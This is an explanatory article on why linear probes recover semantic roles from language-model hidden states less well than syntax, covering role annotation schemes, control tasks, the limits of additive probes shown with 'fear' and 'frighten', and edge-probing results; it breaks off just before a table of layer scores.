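# Why linear probes read semantic roles less well than syntax, and what their partial success shows about meaning in language models

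## Parts of speech, semantic roles and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to find out what information can be read from them. Linear probes recover parts of speech almost perfectly. They do less well on semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, and the size of the gap depends on the set of role labels, the data and the design of the probe. A word's role depends on the sentence around it, so the gap is relevant to how language models represent meaning that depends on context.

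Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, use the sentence "I saw a cat" to illustrate the kinds of label involved. Here is the whole sentence with three of them side by side:

| Word | Part of speech | Syntactic dependency | Semantic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | subject of *saw* | viewer |
| saw | past-tense verb | head of the sentence | (the event itself) |
| a | determiner | modifier of *cat* | (part of *a cat*) |
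| cat | noun | object of *saw* | thing viewed |

A part of speech belongs to a single word, while a dependency label names the grammatical relation between two words. A semantic role also involves a pair, because it is the part that an argument plays relative to a predicate. The predicate is the word, usually a verb, that names an event or state, and the argument is a phrase that names a participant in it or a circumstance of it. Core roles, such as the agent (the doer) and the patient (the one affected), go to a verb's central participants. Non-core roles go to modifiers of time, place, manner or cause, which can accompany almost any verb.

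Grammatical functions often correspond to semantic roles, but not always. Mary is an object in "John gave Mary a book" and the subject in "Mary was given a book by John", but she is the recipient in both. A phrase has a role only relative to a particular verb, so it can have two roles at once. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) discusses a newspaper sentence about a ruling that "could force it to slash its 1989 earnings", where *it* is the party under pressure relative to *force* and the doer relative to *slash*.

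### Four ways of writing down roles

Linguists have not settled on one list of roles, and probe studies use several.

PropBank is a layer of role labels that Palmer and colleagues added to the *Wall Street Journal* text of the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked syntactic trees. Its core roles are numbered Arg0 to Arg5, and the annotators defined each number separately for each verb. For *see*, Arg0 is the viewer and Arg1 the thing viewed, while for *kick*, Arg2 is the instrument. Arg0 is generally the most agent-like argument and Arg1 the most patient-like, but the higher numbers have no consistent meaning across verbs. Non-core roles have the tag ArgM plus a suffix, such as TMP for time, and mean the same thing with every verb. The PropBank project has since added broadcast and web text.

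VerbNet follows the linguist Beth Levin in grouping verbs into classes by the sentence patterns they allow. It has about 30 named roles, such as Agent, Instrument and Experiencer, which are defined the same way for all verbs. In "I saw a cat", for example, *I* is an Experiencer. VerbNet covers only verbs, and only their core roles.

FrameNet starts from types of situation, called frames, and gives each frame its own roles. The commerce frame, which covers both *buy* and *sell*, has the roles Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money. FrameNet's labels are therefore much more specific and numerous.

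Proto-role properties replace the single role label with a set of graded features. Following an idea of the linguist David Dowty, annotators rate each argument on features such as whether it acted with volition, was aware of the event, or changed state. Kuznetsov and Gurevych use eleven such features, and in their example *I* scores 2 for volition.

The choice of annotation scheme changes what a probe has to recover. In both "Chuck bought a car from Jerry" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck", FrameNet labels Chuck the Buyer. PropBank labels him Arg0 in the first and Arg2 in the second, because its numbering stays closer to the grammar of each verb. Palmer and colleagues found that, outside passives, 96.9% of Arg0 phrases in their corpus are subjects, although only 79.0% of subjects are Arg0. When they predicted PropBank roles using only an argument's position in the syntactic tree, they were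 right 64.0% of the time. Adding the verb's identity raised this to 76.6%, and their full statistical system reached 82.0%. Syntactic position was therefore enough to predict most roles, and most of the remaining improvement came from knowing the verb.

Human disagreement can explain only a small part of low role scores on PropBank. When two annotators had marked the same phrase as an argument, they chose the same label 98% of the time for core roles, and 95% of the time with modifiers included. Adjudicators then settled the differences.

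### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Much of the older probing work uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has 12 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers. Every layer mixes in information from other tokens, so *saw* has a different hidden state in "I saw a cat" than in "a rusty saw".

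To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over sentences that already carry labels, stores the hidden states and fits a classifier to them. The model stays frozen: its own weights do not change. For a linear probe the classifier is

scores = W**h** + **b**

where **h** is the hidden state. The matrix W has one row per label. Each row is a list of weights, and a label's score is the weighted sum of the entries of **h** plus a constant from **b**. The label with the highest score wins. Training adjusts W and **b** until the right labels tend to come out on top. With 45 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 1,024 numbers, W has 46,080 weights, which is tiny next to the model itself.

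A role needs two words, so the probe for it commonly takes two hidden states, one for the predicate and one for the argument, joined end to end. The formula then splits into

scores = W₁**h**(predicate) + W₂**h**(argument) + **b**

and the two contributions only ever add. Whatever the argument contributes to the score for "agent", it contributes the same amount under every verb, which makes some combinations of role labels provably impossible for a linear probe when the hidden states carry only the identity of each word. Stronger probes escape this limit. They have a hidden layer, multiply the two vectors together or put a parser on top, and so can compute combinations that a weighted sum cannot.

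A stronger probe may learn the linguistic task from its own training instead of detecting what the model has encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, and its success then reveals little about the model. A linear probe is less able to do this. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, add that a linear probe can score high only if the relation between vectors and labels is linear, so a high score is informative about how the model arranges the information. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no weighted sum picks out.

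This can happen with syntax too. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the grammatical head of each word. A probe that scored pairs of word vectors with a single matrix got 89.0% right, and one with two hidden layers got 93.9%.

### What a score has to beat

A probe that gets 95% of part-of-speech tags right could get most of them from the words alone, since *cat* is nearly always a noun. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, measure how much with a lexical baseline. They train the same probe on word vectors that carry no context, such as those that enter BERT's first layer. The difference between the two scores is what context contributed. In another version, the probe can also use one or two neighbouring words on each side, which separates nearby context from distant context.

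The second comparison is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang compared one with ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two contextual layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on the untrained network, so a score of 97% doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned grammar. Random layers still preserve information about each word's identity and mix in information about its neighbours, and the probe can use this to predict most parts of speech.

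Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task. They gave every word type a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, drawn so that each tag kept roughly its usual frequency. If *cat* drew "adverb", every *cat* in the corpus counted as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

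| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so that probe's near-perfect tagging is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and removed much of the memorising, though the linear probe was still the most selective. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. It scored 71% on the random task, which is high for a model people choose for its simplicity.

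Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes by selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the experimenters swapped the trained model for a random one. It also varies in Hewitt and Liang's results, where subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control accuracy of 75.7% on their untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. They interpret the decline as a sign that word identity is harder to extract from higher layers, which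 is plausible. But because control accuracy varies with the vectors, selectivity is most reliable for comparing two probes on the same vectors, and needs more care when used to compare models or layers.

### Labelling an argument and finding it

Role studies also differ in how much the probe has to do. In some, the researcher supplies the predicate and the argument, and the probe only has to label the role. In others, the system must first identify which parts of the sentence are arguments.

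Palmer and colleagues tested one statistical system on PropBank with and without the arguments already identified, using correct syntactic trees in both cases. Given the arguments, it labelled 82.0% of them correctly. When it had to find them itself, 74.3% of the arguments it proposed were right (its precision) and it recovered 66.4% of those in the text (its recall). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was about 70, roughly 12 points below its score when given the arguments. Having to find the arguments hurt performance most on modifiers. With the most complete trees, for example, the system found and correctly labelled 88.9% of Arg0 phrases but only 45.2% of time expressions.

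Tenney and colleagues, like Kuznetsov and Gurevych, give the probe the arguments, so it only has to label their roles. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the arguments. If one study reports a role score of 90 and another reports 70, this difference in task may be the only reason.

### How much information, and how easy to extract

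Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper objection than the one about control tasks. People often describe probing as measuring how much a vector "encodes" about some property. The standard measure of "how much" is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before anyone looks at the vector R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. They show that under this definition the answer is known before the experiment starts.

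The proof has two steps. First, a model computes its vectors from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about the label T, so the vectors contain at most as much information about T as S does. Second, if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, a fixed procedure can recover S from them, so S contains at most as much information about T as the vectors do. The two amounts are therefore equal. The assumption that the vectors are unique is mild, because the set of sentences is countable and the space of possible vectors is not, leaving aside rounding in computers. A similar argument covers the hidden state of a single token in context, provided that state is also unique.

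Even a randomly initialised network contains as much information about parts of speech and semantic roles as BERT does, provided it keeps sentences distinct. If a probe does better on one network than on the other, or better on nouns than on agents, the difference must come from how easily that probe can extract the information with the amount of training data it has, rather than from information being lost in the model.

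Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors. The initial uncertainty about English parts of speech was 3.61 bits, which BERT's vectors reduced to 0.23 and fastText's to 0.39. BERT's advantage was larger for dependency labels, at 0.55 bits out of 4.48. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText on parts of speech. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because a word's contextual vector also determines which word it is. The probes, however, had finite data and could not extract all of that information.

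Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate information should use the best probe they can build, and that the field should otherwise work out what "ease of extraction" means. They do not define it, and they note that counting a probe's layers does not measure it, since a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. A linear probe is a crude measure of ease, but it has a clear meaning because it tests whether a weighted sum is enough to extract the information. This is a natural test for a neural network, since its later layers start from weighted sums of the earlier layers' outputs.

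### Decodable and causally used

Information is decodable if a trained probe can recover it from a model's vectors. It is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the output in the expected way. Information can be decodable without being causally used. For example, a probe might recover from BERT that Mary is the recipient, even though BERT fills in the next blank without using that information.

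Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Researchers can copy a hidden state from one sentence into the processing of another (patching), remove a component (ablation) or push a hidden state along the direction a probe has found (steering), and then check whether the output changes. The research notes *Probes and Validity* rank such causal results above any probe score because only they test whether the model uses the information.

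In an early study of semantic roles, cited by Kuznetsov and Gurevych, Kovaleva and others found two attention heads in BERT that appeared to track FrameNet relations. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Disabling the two heads did not lower BERT's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. BERT may not have used the role information in those heads, other heads may have carried the same information, or few GLUE questions may depend on who did what to whom. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct.

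## Why a role depends on two words: the verbs fear and frighten

English verbs of emotion are a simple case that a linear probe cannot solve by adding separate contributions from two words. Levin and Grafmiller open *Do You Always Fear What Frightens You?* (2013) with the sentences "Indiana Jones feared the snakes" and "The snakes frightened Indiana Jones". In both, Jones is the experiencer, the one who feels the fear, and the snakes are the stimulus, the thing he fears. But Jones is the subject of *feared* and the object of *frightened*.

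| Verb and argument | Position | VerbNet role | PropBank role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *feared*, Indiana Jones | subject | Experiencer | Arg0 |
| *feared*, the snakes | object | Stimulus | Arg1 |
| *frightened*, the snakes | subject | Stimulus | Arg0 |
| *frightened*, Indiana Jones | object | Experiencer | Arg1 |

The VerbNet column follows the published entries. VerbNet puts *fear* in the class *admire-31.2*, where the order is experiencer, verb, stimulus. PropBank's entry for *frighten* links the verb to VerbNet's class 31.1, with the cause of fear as stimulus and the frightened party as experiencer. PreMOn, a database that republishes VerbNet, gives the order for that class as stimulus, verb, experiencer. Many other verbs follow one of these two patterns. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) lists 40 verbs with the experiencer as subject, such as *admire*, *envy* and *hate*, and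 40 with the experiencer as object, such as *amuse*, *bore* and *shock*.

The example leaves out a second sense of *frighten*. VerbNet's *bully-59.5* (2018), a class for hostile treatment, also contains the verb, with an Agent as subject and a Patient as object. So even the verb and the position together may not determine the role.

### Why no weighted sum works

Suppose a linear probe has to decide whether an argument is an experiencer. With **p** for the predicate's vector and **a** for the argument's, its score is

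s(**p**, **a**) = **u**·**p** + **v**·**a** + b

where **u** and **v** are the weights. A positive score means "experiencer" and a negative score means "not an experiencer". Kuznetsov and Gurevych use a probe of this additive form.

Suppose also that **p** encodes only which verb it is, and **a** encodes only whether the argument is a subject or an object. Adding the scores of the two experiencers gives

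s(fear, subject) + s(frighten, object)
= **u**·fear + **v**·subject + b + **u**·frighten + **v**·object + b

The two stimuli use the same terms in different pairs:

s(fear, object) + s(frighten, subject)
= **u**·fear + **v**·object + b + **u**·frighten + **v**·subject + b

The two totals are always equal. But the first should be positive, because both of its scores belong to experiencers, and the second should be negative. No choice of weights can make this happen, regardless of the amount of training data. Giving the probe separate scores for "experiencer" and "stimulus" and choosing the higher one doesn't help, because the difference between two additive scores is also additive.

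The best additive probe can still get three of the four cases right, labelling both arguments correctly for one kind of verb and one argument for the other. If every clause has one subject and one object, and the two kinds of verb are equally common, its accuracy can reach 75%. If nine clauses in ten have verbs like *frighten*, it can reach 95% while mislabelling half the arguments of verbs like *fear*. A high average can therefore hide a complete failure to tell the two kinds of verb apart.

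An additive probe can capture many other effects of the verb. If one verb makes "experiencer" more likely for all its arguments, **u** can raise the "experiencer" score for all of them. The problem arises only when changing the verb reverses which position should score higher.

Other relations between words have the same structure. A dog is an animal and a rose is a plant, but a dog isn't a plant and a rose isn't an animal, so no score that adds one fixed number for each word can separate the true pairs from the false ones. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) trained linear probes on joined word vectors to recover relations of this kind. Such a probe can succeed in general only if the model's vectors contain more than the identities of the two words.

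### Multiplying the two inputs

A single multiplication solves the problem. Code *fear* as +1 and *frighten* as −1, and code subject as +1 and object as −1:

| Verb | Position | Product | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| fear (+1) | subject (+1) | +1 | experiencer |
| fear (+1) | object (−1) | −1 | stimulus |
| frighten (−1) | subject (+1) | −1 | stimulus |
| frighten (−1) | object (−1) | +1 | experiencer |

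The product is positive exactly when the argument is an experiencer. This is an exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs match, and neither input alone helps predict it.

A product probe, also called a bilinear probe, extends the idea to whole vectors:

s(**p**, **a**) = **p**ᵀM**a** + **u**·**p** + **v**·**a** + b

The matrix M has a weight for every pairing of an entry in **p** with an entry in **a**, so the verb can change the sign of the argument's contribution. A probe with a hidden layer can also do this. In the example above, the absolute value |p + a| is 2 when the codes match and 0 when they differ, and two simple hidden units can compute it.

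A product probe, like other stronger probes, may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. For hidden states of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 1,536 weights per label, while the matrix M alone has 589,824. A product probe could solve the *fear* and *frighten* example even if the language model had not combined the verb with the position in its vectors.

Product probes can still reveal differences between models. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) used one to study facts that relate two entities. The probe represented each relation as a matrix between the two entities' vectors, and the paper compared it with probes that applied a linear map or added a fixed offset. Some language models show the "reversal curse", learning a fact in one direction but failing to infer the reverse. In a model without this problem, the product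 probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9, though the experiment concerned stored facts rather than semantic roles.

Some probes described as bilinear use only one hidden state instead of multiplying two. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) used probes to recover the state of each of the 64 squares from a model trained on a board game. A linear probe with 98,304 weights was 99% accurate. A probe built from products of short learned vectors, one for the square and one for its state, did about as well with 56,582 weights. Its scores are still weighted sums of the entries in one hidden state, so it is a compressed linear probe and the proof above applies to it too.

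### What success and failure show

In the proof, each vector encodes only one simple fact, but real hidden states contain more. By a later layer, the vector for *snakes* may include information about *frightened*.

Copying the verb into the argument's vector isn't enough. If **a** contains the position code and the verb code as separate entries, the probe can still only add them. But suppose a layer of the model has also computed their product, so that

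**a** = (position, verb, position × verb)

The probe can now label all four cases correctly by ignoring **p** and giving the first two entries a weight of 0 and the third a weight of 1. The probe cannot have made this combination itself, so the network that produced the vectors must have made it. Showing that training contributed still requires a comparison with an untrained network.

The data also have to rule out easier solutions. Levin and Grafmiller analysed about 700 uses of the two verbs from a large corpus of American English. With *fear*, 73.2% of stimuli were abstract things or propositions, such as "disapproval" or "that North Korea could collapse", and only 10.1% were human, compared with 33.3% for *frighten*. Experiencers have to be capable of feeling, so a probe could label most of these arguments correctly by detecting whether a phrase refers to people. A sentence like "Gary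 feared Anna" removes this clue, since either person could be the one who is afraid.

A probe trained only on verbs like *fear* may learn to detect subjects, because every experiencer in its training data is a subject. It will then give the wrong answers for *frighten*. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a more general version of this concern, which Marks raised in 2024. He observed that exclusive-or combinations of features are often linearly readable in models, and argued that a probe trained while one feature stays constant could learn the combination instead of the intended feature.

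*Compressed Computation* found that, in a small artificial network, a linear probe could read both a single feature and its exclusive-or with another feature, but the largest weight needed was 4 for the single feature and about 13.3 for the exclusive-or. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the single feature. This helps a researcher looking for a simple feature, but when the target is the experiencer role, the simpler feature is grammatical position. The training data therefore need both kinds of verb, and testing the probe on verbs it has not seen would show whether it has learned more than a list of verbs.

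If the probe fails, the model may still store the verb in one vector and the position in the other, without having combined them. It could use the information in that form, since attention compares tokens by multiplying vectors computed from each one.

A model's behaviour can also reflect the difference between the two kinds of verb, whatever a probe finds. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) asked two chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna, to continue sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because..." and "Gary feared Anna because...". The pronoun in ChatGPT's continuation referred to the object 95% of the time after verbs like *fear*, and never after verbs like *scare*. Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. Both models nearly always explained the emotion by describing its stimulus, as people tend to do. But they could do this without representing anything like an experiencer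 role, if they had learned for each verb whether an explanation usually concerns its subject or its object.

### The same sentences with different labels

PropBank's numbered roles remove this difficulty. In the entry for *fear*, Arg0 is the one who is afraid and Arg1 is what they are afraid of. In the entry for *frighten*, Arg0 is the cause of the fear and Arg1 is the one who is frightened. Both subjects in the example sentences are therefore Arg0, and both objects are Arg1. A linear probe can separate them without using the verb, by giving subjects a positive score for Arg0 and objects a negative one.

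This follows from a decision about what PropBank's labels should mean. *Guidelines for Propbank framers* (Babko-Malaya, 2005) assigns Arg0 to agents, causers and experiencers alike. In "Political concerns worried New England", the subject causes the worry, while in "John's mother worries about her baby", the subject feels it. PropBank treats these as two senses of *worry* but labels both subjects Arg0, so the label alone doesn't show who feels the worry. A probe that recovers Arg0 has solved an easier problem than one that recovers "experiencer".

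PropBank's numbers don't always match grammatical position, though. In PropBank's entry for *panic*, the subject of "You will not panic" is Arg1 because that person undergoes the fear. In "The general marched the soldiers to the tents", an example Babko-Malaya takes from the linguistic literature, the soldiers are the object but are labelled Arg0 because they do the marching. Sentences like this are rare in PropBank's newspaper text.

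The same difficulty can arise even within PropBank. Newer entries add a tag to each argument's number, showing whether the argument is more like a typical agent (PAG) or a typical patient (PPT). The entry for *admire* in PropBank's *Rolesets* tags the admirer, normally the subject, as PPT and the admired party as PAG. For *frighten*, the subject is PAG and the object is PPT. As before, a probe that predicted these tags by adding a score for the verb to a score for the position could not get all four right, even though the two verbs' arguments are numbered the same way.

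Linguists also disagree about whether *fear* and *frighten* share a stimulus role. Levin and Grafmiller argue that they don't. "Did you fear a negative response from fans?" can be asked even if no such response came, but "Did a negative response from fans frighten you?" presupposes that one did. On their analysis, the subject of *frighten* causes the emotion, while the object of *fear* is something the experiencer has an attitude towards.

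A linear probe could succeed if the annotators split "stimulus" into two labels, say "cause" for the subject of *frighten* and "target" for the object of *fear*. The probe can give "experiencer" a constant score of 0. "Target" can start at −1.5 and gain 1 if the verb is *fear* and 1 if the argument is an object, so it scores 0.5 for the object of *fear* and less than 0 for everything else. "Cause" can work the same way for *frighten* and subjects. "Experiencer" then has the highest score whenever neither of the other labels applies, so the probe is right in all four cases. Each new label requires two conditions to hold together, which a weighted sum can detect, whereas "stimulus" had to cover two opposite combinations.

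So a linear probe's success can depend on how linguists divide up the roles, even when the sentences and hidden states stay the same. More specific labels can make the task easier, but they also leave fewer training examples for each label. Scores under different role schemes reflect both effects.

### Parts of speech and dependency labels

Part-of-speech tagging mostly avoids this problem. *Snakes* is a plural noun whether the snakes are feared or frightening. Context matters for ambiguous words such as *fear*, which can be a noun or a verb, but the probe labels only one token, and the surrounding words often show which label is right.

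Dependency labels also involve two words. Jones is the subject of *feared* in one sentence and the object of *frightened* in the other. But "subject" means much the same with every verb, so a probe needs far less information about which verb it is. If the model has marked Jones as a subject in the vector for *Jones*, a weighted sum can detect that mark without using the verb's meaning.

Dependency labels also suit a single vector because, in a basic dependency tree, each word attaches to only one other word. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", *John* attaches to *persuaded* as its object. The tree has no link between *John* and *leave*, although John is the one who would be leaving.

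### One word with several roles

John has two semantic roles in that sentence. He is the person persuaded, relative to *persuaded*, and the person leaving, relative to *leave*. Any probe given only John's vector, however powerful, receives the same input for both verbs, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. A probe could list both roles, but the list wouldn't show which role goes with which verb.

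Ordinary text contains longer chains of verbs that share a participant. PropBank's entry for *frighten* includes a newspaper sentence about disclosures "used by raiders to try to frighten a company's managers". The raiders are the users relative to *used*, the ones trying relative to *try*, and the source of the fear relative to *frighten*.

Adding the predicate's vector solves the problem for John. A linear probe can learn that *leave* raises the score for "doer" and *persuaded* lowers it. But some sentences defeat a linear probe even then, and no amount of work by the language model can help. Consider "Gary feared and frightened Anna". Gary is the experiencer of *feared* and the stimulus of *frightened*, and Anna has the opposite roles. The probe receives one hidden state for each of the four words, so

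s(feared, Gary) + s(frightened, Anna) = s(feared, Anna) + s(frightened, Gary)

This time the equation holds whatever the vectors contain. Even if the model has stored every role perfectly, a linear probe on one layer's hidden states will get at least one of the four pairs wrong. A product probe can get all four right, because it can score Gary's vector differently with each verb. Sentences like this are uncommon, so they would barely lower an average score.

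## Syntax and role labels on the same models: the 2019 edge probing study

Much of the evidence that language models encode syntax better than meaning comes from a 2019 study by Tenney and colleagues. They used one kind of probe to predict parts of speech, grammatical relations and semantic roles from the same models, and concluded that context improves predictions much more on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because it reports separate scores for core roles, non-core roles and proto-role properties, and these scores differ a great deal.

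### The task and the probe

Tenney and colleagues call their method edge probing, because it treats each annotation as a labelled link, or edge, in a sentence. For each test item, the probe receives one or two spans (runs of neighbouring words) and predicts the label. A part of speech needs one span and a role needs two. For example, given the spans *pushed* and *Mary* in "Mary pushed John", the probe should predict Arg0. The part-of-speech and role labels come from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus whose roles follow PropBank. The dependency labels come from a corpus of web text, and the proto-role properties from two much smaller data sets.

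The probe first shrinks each hidden state in a span to 256 numbers, with separate weights for the predicate and the argument. It then pools each span into one vector by taking a learned weighted average of its tokens. It joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network that gives each label its own yes-or-no score. The probe receives only the hidden states inside the two spans, so it can use information about other words only if the model has already mixed it into those states.

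The probe in this study is stronger than a linear probe, so the limits of weighted sums can't explain a low score, and a high score doesn't show that a linear probe would have succeeded.

The study compared four models:

- CoVe, a network trained to translate English into German
- ELMo
- GPT, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, which reads from left to right
- BERT, in a 12-layer and a 24-layer version

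For GPT and BERT, the probe did best when it could learn a weighted average of all the layers, and the scores below come from that version. Every model had a lexical baseline. Only ELMo had two further comparisons: a version with random weights above the word vectors, and a probe that could see a small window of neighbouring words.

### How much context helps with each kind of label

The table gives F1 scores for the 24-layer BERT. Constituent labels name the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase or verb phrase.

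| Label | Training items | Lexical baseline | With context | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.1 million | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 1.9 million | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 204,000 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| All roles | 599,000 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Core roles | 411,000 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77% |
| Non-core roles | 170,000 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 43% |
| Proto-roles, first set | 7,600 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
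| Proto-roles, second set | 4,900 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it:

share of error removed = (with context − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

For dependencies, context adds 15.2 of the 19.8 points the baseline was short of a perfect score, or 77%. This share matters because the baselines leave different amounts of room for improvement. For parts of speech, context adds only 8.8 points, but the baseline was just 11.9 points short.

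By this measure, PropBank's core roles are no harder than syntax, at least with this probe. Context removes the same share of error for them as for dependency labels, and slightly more than for parts of speech. Constituent labels, which are purely syntactic, improve less. The shortfall is in non-core roles and proto-role properties. The combined score of 92.3 doesn't show this, because about 70% of the role items in the test set are core roles.

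Core and non-core roles make the fairest comparison in the table because both come from the same corpus and start from almost the same baseline. Context removes 77% of the error for core roles and 43% for non-core roles. The difference is similar for ELMo (72% and 35%) and GPT (77% and 39%). Tenney and colleagues attribute the gap to the close tie between core roles and syntax, which fits the earlier finding by Palmer and colleagues that syntactic position alone predicts most PropBank roles. Non-core labels such as purpose and cause depend more on what the words mean.

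The proto-role results are less certain. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the true figure for the second set could plausibly be from 6% to 21%. The probe also had very few examples to learn from. Finally, the calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may be false because annotators can reasonably disagree about judgements such as whether a participant was aware of an event.

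Context can help a lot even when there is little training data. With only 6,900 training items, it removed 60% of the error in labeling how two things are related, such as cause and effect. But Tenney and colleagues found that a list of the words in the sentence was enough to produce more than 70% of ELMo's improvement on this task, since a word like "caused" often reveals the relation. Proto-role properties may lack such obvious clues.

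### How far away the useful context is

Averaged over all tasks, the window probe closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo with one extra token on each side, and 79% with two. It matched ELMo on constituent labels and recovered 80–90% of ELMo's improvement on parts of speech, dependencies and core roles.

A probe can therefore score highly on core roles with very little context. In "Mary was given a book by John", *was* before the verb and *by* before *John* are strong signs that the sentence is passive, and a probe that has learned to use them doesn't need a general representation of who did what to whom.

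The window probes fell further short on non-core roles, proto-role properties and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). ELMo improved less on the first two, and Tenney and colleagues conclude that its improvements there came largely from distant words. Distance mattered for syntax too. ELMo lost only 7 points when the two words of a dependency were eight tokens further apart, while the window probes and the random network got worse rapidly.

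The random version of ELMo clearly beat the lexical baseline, but training accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement.

### The same question with linear probes

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, tested many of the same models with linear probes. They did not use PropBank roles, but one of their tasks is similar. In it, the probe labels each preposition's function, which is what the word itself contributes, and its role, which is the relation it expresses in that sentence. In "I went to ohm after reading some of the reviews", the annotators labeled the function of *after* as Time and its role as Explanation. The reading came before the visit and also explains it.

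| Label | Context-free vectors (%) | BERT, best layer (%) | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.5 | 96.7 | 66% |
| Preposition's function | 51.5 | 90.1 | 80% |
| Preposition's role | 40.8 | 79.2 | 65% |

Context raises the probe's scores on both preposition labels by about 38 points, but the probe still makes twice as many errors on the role as on the function. Even so, context removes about the same share of errors in labeling a preposition's role as in labeling a part of speech. The linear probe beat the best earlier purpose-built system, which scored 66.9% on roles. The scores are all multiples of 1/456, which suggests a test set of 456 prepositions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

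The probe in this task receives only the preposition's hidden state, so BERT must have encoded the information about the surrounding phrases in that state.

For labels on pairs of words, Liu and colleagues also gave the probe the two vectors multiplied entry by entry, which makes it a limited product probe rather than the additive probe described earlier. It scored 93.9% on semantic dependency labels, which describe relations of meaning between two words. On syntactic dependency labels, it scored 93.9% in web text and 96.2% in newspaper text.

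Some syntactic tasks were much harder than labeling a preposition's role. With BERT's best layer, the probe scored 67.9% at naming the phrase three levels above a word in the syntactic tree and 47.8 at finding the parts joined by a word like *and*. A linear probe's success seems to depend more on how much of the sentence's structure a label involves than on whether linguists classify the label as syntax or semantics.

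### Where in the model each label appears

If roles depend on syntax, a model might compute syntax in its early layers and roles in later ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, using the edge probing tasks and two measures.

The first measure uses the weights the probe learns when it averages the layers. If layer ℓ has weight s(ℓ), and the weights add up to 1, the centre of gravity is the sum of ℓ × s(ℓ). A higher value means that the probe relies more on later layers. The second measure adds layers one at a time. The authors trained a probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) from each new layer. The expected layer is then

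Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

with both sums starting at layer 1. This is roughly the average layer at which the probe first gets an item right, leaving out items that need no context.

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. Older language-processing software followed a similar order, tagging words, then parsing the sentence, then labelling roles. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers. For proto-role properties, the weights were almost equal across layers and the score rose gradually through nearly the whole model. The results did not show whether BERT had trouble representing these properties or whether semantic information is naturally harder to localise.

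The order holds only on average. One of the paper's examples begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where *toronto* is a sports team. According to the conference poster, the probe settled on the role Arg1 by layer 2 or 3 of the 12-layer BERT, while its label for *toronto* changed from a place to an organisation in layers 3 to 7. The role came first, and may have helped to identify the team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where *china today* is a television network, the order was more typical. The probe labelled the name as a proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and an organisation in layers 4 and 5, and began to favour the agent role in layers 6 to 9.

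Liu and colleagues' results for single layers give a less tidy picture. These are scores for their 24-layer BERT:

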